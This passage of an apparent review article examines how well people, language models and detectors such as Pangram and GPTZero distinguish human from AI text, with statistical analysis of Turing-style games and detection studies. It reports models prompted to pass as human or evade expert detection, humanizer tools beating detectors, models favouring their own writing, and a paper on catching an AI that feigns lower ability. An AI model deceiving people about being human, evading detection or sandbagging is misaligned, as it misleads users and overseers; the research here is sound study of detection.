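To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and analytical tone. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to identify the human answer in a pair from the differences between the two answers. It was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% of those with GPT-5's. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to people's, but nearly all of them still differed in ways that the regression could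 use. The regression learned from labelled pairs, while each person saw one unlabelled pair, so untrained readers shouldn't be expected to reach 92.5%. That score may also understate the information in the texts, because the researchers chose the features from the cues that judges mentioned.

To measure readout, the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict each type of judge's choices. This gave them one set of weights for how the features actually separated the sources and another for how the judges used those features. They compared the two sets using two cosine similarities, each calculated by multiplying the matching weights, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the two sets' vector lengths. Overlap ignores the sign of each weight, so it measures whether judges relied on the right features. Alignment keeps the sign, so it also measures whether judges drew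 the right conclusions from those features.

Suppose only two features matter: length, with a weight of −4 because longer answers tend to be the machine's, and typos, with a weight of +3 because answers with more typos tend to be human. A judge who ignores typos and correctly takes the longer answer for the machine's has weights of −4 and 0, so the overlap and the alignment are both 16/(5 × 4) = 0.8. If the judge instead takes the longer answer for the human one, the weights are +4 and 0. The overlap is still 0.8, but the alignment is −0.8. GPT-4 came close to making this error when asked to pick the human answer.

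| Judge, source of the machine answers | Overlap, pick the AI / pick the human | Alignment, pick the AI / pick the human |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.57 / −0.76 |
| People, GPT-5 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.35 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

Overlap can't be negative, so even random weights produce a fair amount of it. The overlap of 0.57 for people looking for the human among GPT-5's pairs was not significantly higher than the overlap from random weights.

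People misjudged GPT-5's answers largely because they kept relying on length, which had been the best clue to GPT-4 but no longer distinguished AI answers from human ones. Punctuation and typos did, but people made little use of them. Judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week relied on punctuation and typos instead of length, and were more accurate at picking the AI's answer. They did no better than other people at picking the human answer. The researchers suspect that many people still judge by habits they learned from older chatbots. That fits the data, although frequent users may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to practice.

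For the third measure, GPT-4o labelled each written explanation with the features it mentioned and whether they counted towards a human or a machine. Two researchers checked a tenth of the explanations by hand. With GPT-4's answers, the alignment between people's explanations and their choices was 0.64 for "pick the AI" and 0.62 for "pick the human". GPT-4's alignment was only 0.10 and 0.18, and GPT-5's was 0.30 for both. GPT-5's explanations often named features that did predict its choices, but got the direction wrong for some of them. They listed analytical tone, readability and detail as signs of AI, but GPT-5 tended to choose answers with more of these as the human ones.

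The regression may make GPT-5's explanations look worse than they are, because it estimates the weight of each feature with the others held constant. If the answers GPT-5 attributed to AI were more analytical and more heavily punctuated, punctuation could account for most of its choices, and analytical tone could get a small weight in the opposite direction. An explanation that mentioned analytical tone would then be reasonable. The results for people compare the average explanation with the average choice across about 950 people per instruction, so they don't show that individuals know their own reasons.

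### Judging conversations

Models had done badly at judging conversations two years earlier. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* used 500 transcripts, half of conversations with a human and half with a machine, from more than 6,000 earlier live tests. GPT-3.5 judged 31.4% of them correctly and GPT-4 judged 36.4% correctly. 109 students, who read 50 transcripts each, were right 48.6% of the time, and the people who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time.

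Both the models and the students scored below 50%, the students only slightly. GPT-4 recognised 35% of the humans and about 38% of the machines, which gives a d′ of about −0.7 with almost no response bias. The students' d′ was about −0.1, which is close to guessing. The paper reports no significant difference between the students and the models. Its p-value of 0.81 is probably a misprint for 0.08, which is what its z of 1.75 implies. GPT-4 called the best GPT-4 chatbot human 71% of the time and the students called it human 78% of the time, in both cases more often than they called the real people human.

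GPT-4 did better when it read 50 transcripts in a row with its earlier verdicts still in the prompt, and it judged 58% correctly. It wasn't told whether those verdicts were correct, but it could compare the conversations with one another, as the students could. With 50 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 71%, so the true improvement may be much smaller than measured.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tested language models on pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. They dropped games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557 pairs. GPT-5 picked the human correctly in 64.8% of them, GPT-4.1 in 53.7%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in 38.7%.

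The researchers then had the models read one conversation at a time and, instead of giving a verdict, rate how well 32 statements described it, such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining". They trained a simple classifier on the ratings, and it was right 70.6% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B's ratings and 77.5% with GPT-5's. So a model that did worse than chance at naming the human could still describe the conversations well enough for a program to tell them apart. But it could not tell which descriptions pointed to a machine, and some of those were surprising. In a shorter version of the list, for example, natural and idiomatic phrasing counted towards a machine. Hasan and colleagues derived the statements from GPT-5's reasons for its verdicts on the same 557 pairs, which may have raised the classifier's accuracy slightly.

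Hager and colleagues then tested newer models on the same pairs.

| Judge | All 557 pairs | Machine without a persona prompt | Machine with a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People who held the conversations | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Almost all of the judging models' mistakes came in pairs where GPT-4.5 or LLaMa had the persona prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person. There were 271 such pairs, so scores of 58% or 59% are probably above chance, but not by much. The column without a persona includes 61 games with ELIZA, which both judging models recognised every time, but Opus 4.6 would still be right about 95% of the time without those games.

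The commercial detector GPTZero did better than any language model and was right about 89.4% of the pairs. It estimates the probability that a language model produced the text, and the persona prompt barely affected it. But it was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, whose text doesn't come from a language model. Longer reasoning didn't consistently change the language models' accuracy. Opus 4.6's accuracy differed by no more than half a point with and without it, while a smaller Claude model did five points worse with the most reasoning than with none.

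The judges were also newer than the machines they judged. The conversations date from early 2025 or before and involve GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1. Hager and colleagues point out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on text from those models. They may even have been trained on transcripts of the games, which were already public. The version of GPT-4 that Zhao and colleagues used, an older judge without this advantage, scored 48.3%. The 78% is better treated as a score against older chatbots until a model is tested on conversations with machines as new as itself.

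### What a model represents and what it answers

The ratings that Hasan and colleagues collected suggest that a model can contain useful information about a text that isn't reflected in the model's verdict. Laubrock tested this directly in November 2026. He studied six small open models from four developers, each before and after the post-training that makes it an assistant. His German texts were 300 chat messages of 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each set paired machine texts with human originals on the same topics.

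As a model reads a text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at every word. Laubrock trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell human from machine texts using only these activations, and compared it with scores taken from the model's own answers about the same texts. He reports d′, a measure of how well each method separates the two kinds of text, under the convention that divides by √2 for paired comparisons. His figures can therefore be converted into the share of human–machine pairs that each method would order correctly.

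| Texts | Probe on the model's activations (median) | Assistant models' own answers (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 83% | 28–58% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | 24–52% |
| Textbook summaries | over 99% | 36–68% |

The models therefore represented the difference between the texts but mostly didn't use it, or used it backwards. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the information was also available in the words themselves. Moving the threshold between "human" and "AI" can't help a judge that ranks pairs in the wrong order, because it doesn't change the ranking.

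Larger commercial models had a milder version of the problem. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the machine's chat messages, which they and two smaller models then judged. None of the four labelled more than 16% of the machine messages as AI, and the two that had written them recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own. But Opus 4.6's confidence ratings scored machine messages as more likely to be AI than human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 82% for people in a separate experiment. Opus 4.6 could therefore tell the messages apart about as well as people could, but it rarely answered "AI". The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked the messages correctly only 20% to 34% of the time, so it usually rated the human messages as more likely to be AI.

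Post-training usually made the open models' answers worse. It lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Where Laubrock could examine versions from different stages, the drop mostly came at the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example conversations, possibly because those examples don't cover the task. He searched all 939,344 conversations from that stage of OLMo 2's training and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training did improve some models' answers about the truth of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

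Laubrock tested this idea by training versions of OLMo 2. All of them got the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. One also got 1,994 news texts correctly labeled "human" or "AI", and another got the same texts with random labels. Each figure is again the share of pairs in the right order.

| Test texts | After random labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | 54% | over 99% |
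| Local newspaper segments | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 51% | 84% |
| Chat messages | 44% | 34% |

Training on two thousand news examples made the model excellent at judging news and good at judging textbook summaries that a different model had written, but worse at judging chat messages. The texts seem to be the reason, because a word-counting program trained on the same kind of news also ranked the chat messages backwards, tending to rate people's messages as more machine-like than the machine's. Some features typical of machine-written news are evidently typical of human chat messages, so no single description of AI writing works for both.

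These results come from small models and German texts, with only 61 human chat messages and 14 original newspaper articles, so the percentages are rough. But the reversal on chat messages appeared with the probes, the word counts and the model's answers.

### Recognising and favouring their own text

A judge that could recognise its own writing could easily spot the machine when the machine is a copy of itself. Earlier findings conflicted on whether models can do this. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether each of ten models could tell if it had written a given text. Most scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering "no", and most rarely answered "yes". When they had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did about as well as chance.

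*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether up to 21 models could recognize their own text. Models did better when they compared their own text with another model's than when they judged one text alone. In the comparisons, they mostly picked the better text as their own. They were nearly always right against weaker models and below chance against stronger ones, and the text a model picked was usually the one it rated higher for quality. Quality doesn't explain everything, because most models still scored slightly above 50% against models of equal strength.

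Some models also show an internal sign of recognizing their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that each of five models was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. As with Laubrock's probes, an internal difference doesn't mean the model can use it when asked who wrote a text.

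GPT-5 was the best judge in the Strange Stories experiment, where the machine answers were its own. Baidya and colleagues' conclusion that a model can't reliably detect its own output is therefore too general. They based it on Mistral-7B, which had an AUC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on its own answers.

GPT-4's choices in ECHO suggested a preference for its own style, but not all models have such a preference. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other models rated them, and the differences on one benchmark ranged from −38% to +90%. Training can also create the preference, though not reliably. After St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to recognise its own text, it ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average in an unrelated quality comparison. When they trained it to claim another model's text instead, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher.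 Llama 3.1 8B, however, mostly ranked its own answers lower after the same training.

### Accuracy by kind of question

None of these studies reports how accurate language models are on different kinds of question, such as moral and factual ones. Zhao and colleagues used only questions about characters in stories. Hager and colleagues broke down their results by the type of machine and the length of the conversation. Baidya and colleagues tested their judges on HC3, whose questions come from five sources, but gave one score for the whole collection.

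The closest evidence compares kinds of text. Laubrock's results differ between chat, news and textbooks. *C-ReD* (2026), a collection of Chinese texts, shows that language models generally fail as judges without help but do much better when given a description of the subject or style, though academic writing is difficult even then. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), another Chinese collection, programs built for detection were most accurate on legal texts and mostly did worse on literature and news. These differences could come from the human writers as easily as from the subject, as they could in HC3.

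ECHO's existing data could give a first answer on how the accuracy of model judges varies with question type. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini have already judged its 700 pairs, and each pair belongs to one of the ten question types. With only about 70 pairs per type, the verdicts could be enough to detect a difference of 25 points between two types, but probably not one of 10.

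## What near-chance accuracy shows

People were right about half of the time when they judged ChatGPT's short stories, a chatbot's answers to newspaper readers and GPT-5's game theory problems. Calling these texts indistinguishable from human ones can mean that these readers couldn't tell, or that the texts contain nothing that would let anyone tell. The second claim is much stronger, and a score of 50% supports it only if four conditions hold. The experiment must have been big enough to reveal a difference. The judges must have tried, and have known enough to succeed. They mustn't have been reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others, because those results could average out to 50%. It must also be impossible for any other judge to do better with the same texts.

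### "Not significantly different from chance"

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, a mistake Lakens explains in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. A significance test checks whether the data rule out one value, which here is 50%. If 53 of 100 judgements are right, the data don't rule out 50%, but they don't rule out 60% either, so they don't show that judges "performed at chance".

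An experiment can show that accuracy is too close to 50% to matter, but not that it is exactly 50%. The researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If they choose five percentage points either way, an equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one of whether the data rule out a true accuracy of 45% or less and the other of whether they rule out 55% or more. If the data rule out both, accuracy is equivalent to chance by that standard. Checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between 45% and 55% gives the same result.

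If 51% of 400 independent judgements are right, the 90% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 46.9% to 55.1%. It extends past 55%, so the result is inconclusive about whether accuracy is within five points of chance. With 1,000 judgements, the interval runs from 48.4% to 53.6%, which shows that accuracy is within that margin. If judges are guessing, an experiment needs about 860 judgements for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is within five points of chance, and about 5,400 to show that it is within two.

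A difference can be statistically distinguishable from zero and still be too small to matter. In Lakens's example, researchers want to show that tiring people out by having them carry heavy boxes doesn't change their mood. They have decided that a difference of less than half a point is too small to matter, and mood differs by 0.32 points between the groups. With 15 people per group, the data rule out neither zero nor a meaningful difference, but with 200 per group and the same averages, they rule out both. Similarly, judges who were right in 51.5% of 10,000 independent trials would be better than guessing, but not by enough for most purposes.

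Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) applied an equivalence test to a detection experiment in *BEAGLE*. Their system makes a language model behave like a beginner learning to program, with gaps in its knowledge and repeated debugging, because models told to play a struggling student tend to write correct code anyway. The researchers showed 71 people records of work by real students and by the system. The judges tended to answer "real" and were right 450 times out of 852 (52.8%).

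The ordinary test just missed significance (p = 0.053). The equivalence test, with a margin of 0.3 in d′, was significant (p = 0.038). For an unbiased judge who sees one record at a time, a d′ of 0.3 means an accuracy of 56%. So these judges were probably slightly better than guessing but almost certainly less than 56% accurate. That is more informative than "no significant difference", but whether the judges count as "equivalent" to chance depends on the margin. A teacher who cared about accuracy three points above chance would need a narrower margin.

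### Judges who could have succeeded

Judges who click at random to collect their fee score 50% on average, the same as attentive judges who can't tell human from machine. Including an obviously poor machine as a control helps distinguish the two. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges took ELIZA for the human only 23% of the time, so most of them must have been paying attention. Without such a control, inattention can hide real ability. If a third of the judges guess and the rest are right 60% of the time, average accuracy is only 57%.

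ELIZA is a crude control, though. Judges who catch it can spot a very bad imitation, but they might still miss a small difference between two fluent texts. OpenAI's GPT-3 experiment had a better check. Accuracy varied across its eight model sizes, so the procedure could evidently detect differences of intermediate size.

It is harder to ensure that participants are skilled than that they pay attention. Russell and colleagues' experienced editors were right about 95% of the time, while people with little experience of writing with chatbots were right about 52% of the time on the same articles. If the researchers had tested only the inexperienced group, they could have concluded that GPT-4o's articles were indistinguishable from those in the New York Times.

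### When errors cancel out

If judges are right 80% of the time on moral questions and 20% of the time on factual ones, their average is 50%, although they aren't guessing on either. To check for this, researchers can compare accuracy on individual questions with the spread that chance would produce. With 100 judgements per question, guessing gives a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a question with 30% or 70% accuracy stands out. Average accuracy on the GPT-3 articles was 52%, but accuracy on one article was 12%, far below what guessing would produce.

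Average accuracy well below 50% is evidence that human and machine answers differ, because guessing would be right about half the time. A perfect copy of human conversation would have fooled Jones and Bergen's judges in 50% of games. GPT-4.5 with its persona fooled them in 73%, which was a great success by Turing's standard but also means that its messages differed from people's in a way the judges misread.

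### Professors, GPT-5 and 67 trained judges

An experiment by Golub and colleagues from February 2026 tests nearly every step of the argument. They collected about 150 problems from game theory courses at Berkeley, Columbia, Harvard, Penn and Yale, and had GPT-5 write over 100 more with each of two prompts. The short prompt listed the topics and asked for original questions. The long prompt had 277 lines and included a warning that an expert would try to identify the author. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro solved all the problems and rewrote them in one style, so that only the content could reveal the author. The researchers kept 90 problems from each source.

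The judges were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in game theory. Each classified 40 problems as human-written or machine-written, with the two kinds equally likely. One group saw the long-prompt problems with solutions, another saw them without solutions, and a third saw the short-prompt problems with solutions.

The judges averaged 50.9%, with no obvious experts among them. The best judge was right 70% of the time and the worst 30%, but 67 people flipping coins would typically produce a best of 68% and a worst of 32%. Neither the judges' level of study nor their own predictions of their accuracy predicted how well they did. No group of problems stood out as easy or hard, but this check was weak because each problem got only about six verdicts. Chance alone gave the problems' scores a standard deviation of about 20 points, enough to hide differences as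 large as those between Nov and colleagues' medical questions.

The judges also may not have read thoroughly. They spent a median of 30 seconds per problem, but the professors' problems averaged 149 words and the solutions another 293, which few people could read in that time.

The researchers then pooled all 2,680 verdicts and asked whether the two kinds of problem differ at all. If professors and GPT-5 wrote interchangeable problems, the labels "human" and "machine" would be arbitrary, and swapping them around wouldn't make the judges systematically more or less accurate. The randomisation test uses this idea:

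1. Keep every verdict as the judges gave it, and calculate accuracy with the true labels.
2. Hand out the labels again at random, with the same number of each, and recalculate accuracy with the same verdicts.
3. Repeat this many times. Golub and colleagues did it 10,000 times.
4. Count how many of the random labellings give an accuracy at least as high as the true one. Add one to this count and to the number of random labellings, because the true labelling is itself one of the possibilities, and divide. The result is the p-value.

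Suppose three judges classify four problems, of which professors wrote A and B and GPT-5 wrote C and D. All three judges call A human, two call B human, one calls C human and none calls D human, so 10 of the 12 verdicts are correct. There are six ways to label two of the four problems "human", and the same verdicts would score 10, 8, 6, 6, 4 and 2 under them. The true labels give the highest score, but that would happen by chance one time in six, so p is 0.17. With two human and two machine problems, p can't be smaller than that, however good the judges are.

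The six labellings average 6 out of 12, or 50%. The average would be the same even if the judges called nearly every answer human, because each problem's answer is labelled human in half of the labellings.

Golub and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the random labellings matched the 50.9% from the real data (p = 0.014), and they conclude that the judges as a group detected a difference that no single judge could. But their random labellings averaged 48.8%, when equal numbers of each label should give 50%.

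The reported shuffle average of 48.8% probably comes from combining the groups. The judges saw five sets of 90 problems, three of them from GPT-5, so 60% of the 450 labels were "machine". The judges answered "human" 56% of the time, so shuffling the labels across all five sets would make them right in 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 48.8% of cases. But half of the problems each judge saw were human, so judges who guessed with the same tendency to answer "human" would have scored 50% and looked better than the average shuffle.

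Measured from 50%, the pooled result has a p-value of about 0.18, which is no evidence of a difference. This explanation also fits the odd fact that the two groups that saw solutions had p-values of 0.105 and 0.488 separately but 0.002 when pooled.

Judges may have done slightly better than chance when they saw solutions and reported medium or high confidence. They were right in 53.4% of 920 such judgements. Golub and colleagues give p = 0.0006 for this in their results and p = 0.012 in their conclusion. Tested against 50%, p would be about 0.02 if the judgements are independent. This is weak evidence that judges sometimes noticed a difference and knew they had, particularly because the researchers divided the data in several ways.

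Their programs provide much better evidence that the problems differed. The researchers measured nine features, such as the number of words and equations, and trained a logistic regression on four-fifths of the problems to classify the rest. It was right 70.0% of the time on the long-prompt problems and 66.7% on the short-prompt ones. With 180 problems in each comparison, both are more than four standard errors above 50%. So the conclusion that the sources differ is probably right, although the judges didn't establish it.

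The most consistent feature was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Solutions to the professors' problems were on average 2.27 times as long as the problems, compared with 1.96 times for GPT-5's problems from the short prompt and 1.66 times for those from the long one. Gemini wrote all the solutions, so the professors' problems seem to need more reasoning per word. The instructions to evade detection backfired on this measure, moving GPT-5's problems further from the professors'.

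Golub and colleagues warn against reading too much into the programs' success, because the clues are specific to these prompts. Simple numbers, for example, pointed to a machine author with the long prompt but to a human author with the short one. A researcher who knew the clues could probably write a prompt that avoids them. That would matter for detecting GPT-5's problems next year, but the human and machine problems in this study still differed.

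### The limit on any judge

The programs did better than the judges, and a better program might do better still. Texts are indistinguishable only if even the best possible judge cannot tell them apart, and statistics has an exact description of that judge.

Imagine a list of every possible answer to a question, with the probability that a person would give it and the probability that the model would. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

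TV = ½ Σ |P(human gives x) − P(model gives x)|

It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never give the same answer. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the lowest possible error rate when the judge sees one text at a time and both sources are equally likely. The best judge always names the source more likely to have produced the text, so it errs only when the less likely one did. Its error rate comes to ½(1 − TV), which means that

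best accuracy on single answers = ½ + TV/2

Suppose that when asked what makes a good friend, people say "loyalty" 50% of the time, "listening" 30% and "humour" 20%, while a model says "loyalty" 30%, "listening" 30% and "humour" 40%. The total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.2. The best judge labels "loyalty" human and "humour" machine, guesses on "listening", and is right 60% of the time. Nobody can do better, because the answers contain no more information.

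Pairs are easier. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit on the AUC, and therefore on accuracy in pairs:

best accuracy on pairs ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2 this is 68%. A judge could reach that figure if one human answer in five contained something no model would write, one machine answer in five contained something no person would write, and the rest were identical. Neither answer would contain a giveaway in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. The judge would guess on those and get half right, and would get the other 36% right, for a total of 32% + 36% = 68%. If the clues are fainter and more spread out, the best accuracy at the same TV is lower, as in the friendship example, where it is 63%. Whatever form the clues take, the best accuracy on pairs lies between the single-answer figure and the limit.

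A judge's score therefore puts a lower limit on TV but no upper limit. The 50.9% score in the game theory experiment is consistent with a TV as low as 0.02, but the regression scored 70% on the same problems, so TV was at least about 0.4. With the verdicts reversed, GPT-4.5's 73% deception rate implies a TV of at least 0.27 between its conversations and people's. To show that TV is small, a researcher would have to know that the judge was close to the best possible, which no experiment with ordinary readers can establish. Zhao and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing encoding from readout. In their data, a regression could identify the human answer in 92.5% of pairs that people found hard.

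Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models improve, so that even the best detector will eventually fail. If TV falls below 0.2, no detector can reach an AUC of 0.7. They estimated TV by sorting all words into five crude groups, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text they were trained to imitate. But developers train current chatbots further to be helpful and polite, not to match the average web page, so chatbots could become better writers while moving away from how people write. In the stories experiment, GPT-5 was closer to people than GPT-4 was, but not nearly close enough for the best detector to fail.

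There is also no single total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. Schnell points out that the writing of a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language does not come from one source, and that a model's output changes with its version and prompt. A finding about professors and one GPT-5 prompt applies only to those two sources.

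### More text and better questions

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply to Sadasivan and colleagues that a small total variation distance (TV) makes detection hard only if the judge sees a single short text. In their example, one post from a social media account might be nearly useless for telling whether the account is a bot, but anyone can read hundreds of its posts.

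As the number of samples grows, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 unless the two sources are identical. In the friendship example, a judge whose rule is right 60% of the time on one answer could apply it to 25 answers by the same author and go with the majority. The judge would then be right about 85% of the time, and about 98% of the time with 101 answers. When the clues are faint, the number of samples needed rises with 1/TV², so halving the difference between the sources quadruples the text a judge needs.

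These figures assume that the samples are independent and all come from one source. Sentences in an essay aren't independent, and Schnell notes that a longer text never makes the best judge worse but may not reduce the error to zero. If a model differs from people only in opening with a compliment, another page gives the judge no new evidence. Real readers may also fail to use the extra evidence, as in the GPT-3 experiment, where longer articles were no easier to judge. But most of the experiments with near-chance results used one answer per author, which is the hardest case for any judge.

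Choosing the questions can also help. Schnell treats each way of questioning as a separate experiment with its own TV. A live judge can look for the questions on which people and machines differ most, and can base each question on the previous answer. The judge could also ask a fixed list of questions, so the best live test is at least as informative as the best fixed one.

*Capability Inversion*, a theoretical paper, suggests looking for areas where an AI overestimates people. An AI can pretend to be worse than it is, but to do this convincingly it needs an accurate estimate of how good people are. If it greatly overestimates them in even one area, a well-designed test will detect it because it does too well. For example, a model told to act like an ordinary person and name as many African capitals as it can might overestimate people and list 40, when many would give up after ten. This is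 the same problem Turing discussed with arithmetic.

### More judges

Pooling judges' verdicts is another way to gather evidence, and in theory it could make a signal reliable even if it is too weak for any one person to use. If 101 independent judges are each right 53.4% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 75% of the time. With about 580 such judges, it would be right 95% of the time.

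In practice the judges all read the same text and share many beliefs about chatbots. Even if the correlation between their verdicts were only 0.05, a majority vote of 101 judges would be about as accurate as one of 17 independent judges, and would be right only about 61% of the time.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when most people share a wrong idea. Readers of poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets were right 46.6% of the time, 3.4 percentage points below chance. A majority of 101 independent readers with that accuracy would be wrong about 75% of the time. A large crowd can therefore show that two sources differ even if most people mislabel them, but its vote identifies the source of a particular text only if it is known whether the majority tends to be right or wrong.

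### Text that software can separate

By 2025, software could separate machine text from human text in several genres where people struggle to do so. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an older open detector based on RoBERTa. They used 1,992 passages from news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, and machine versions generated by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

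On passages of medium length or longer, Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse. It did slightly worse on short passages, but still did well below 50 words. It also caught most text that a "humanizer" program had rewritten to evade detection. The other detectors were less reliable on both short and humanized text. Pangram's scores for human and machine text were closest together on restaurant reviews, though still far apart. In another study, 151 consumers were right 53% of the time on fake restaurant reviews, but those were different reviews, so the comparison is loose. Hager and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison because they cover the same conversations. GPTZero picked the human in about 89% of them, while the people who had held the conversations were right 55% of the time.

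Accusing someone because of a detector's score is still unsafe. Raising a detector's threshold prevents some false accusations but lets more machine text through. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that a school or company first set the share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, then compare how much machine text each detector catches. With that share capped at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught machine text reliably.

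Schnell considers a weaker detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being machine-written. If half are machine-written, the chance is 95%. He also describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of those essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, so adding machine text made them look more human to the detectors. Those detectors are old, and others trained on the right kind of essay showed no such bias. But a detector, like a judge, can work on one collection and fail on another.

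### What readers will not notice

A score near 50%, from enough judgements and with a decent control, shows only that similar readers, shown similar texts, will not notice which ones a machine wrote. For many purposes, that is what matters. A scammer has to fool the person reading the message, not a detector such as Pangram. A survey company that relies on staff to spot chatbot answers will miss most of them if the staff are guessing, even though the answers may contain clear statistical traces. The same is true of an examiner or a moderator who works by eye.

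Differences that nobody notices can still have effects. Golub and colleagues describe a professor who is short of time and has a model write the exam. Each problem looks fine to the professor, the students and any colleague who checks it. But if the pattern in their data holds, a class that practises on such problems does less reasoning per word of set-up than one that practises on the professor's own, and this could go on for years without anyone having a reason to complain.

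The finding doesn't apply to readers who edit machine text for a living or to people who can ask follow-up questions. An instructor who is unsure who wrote an essay can ask the student to defend its argument or apply it to a new case. Schnell recommends this over further analysis of the essay because it produces new evidence about the student. People who haven't been warned that a machine may be involved will probably notice even less than the judges did.

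Near-chance accuracy is weak evidence about thought or intelligence. The score depends on the judge as much as on the machine, and Zhao and colleagues argue that when judges fail to use information that is in the text, the result mainly reflects the judges' limits. The score also depends on the prompt. A persona doubled GPT-4.5's deception rate, which does not mean that it doubled the model's intelligence. ELIZA also fooled some judges, although it understands nothing.

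Turing described a harder test, in which the interrogator could ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. If experts chose the most revealing questions and still could not tell a machine from a human after hours, the machine would have shown at least the abilities those questions call for. Philosophers could still dispute whether it was thinking. But the experiments with near-chance results mostly showed judges one short answer on a subject the researchers had picked, and in Jones and Bergen's live games judges mostly made small talk.

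Marking a model's answers is a more direct way to find out how well it reasons about people or game theory. GPT-5 could usually pick its own answers to the Strange Stories out of a pair, and people sometimes could, but all of those answers explained the story correctly.
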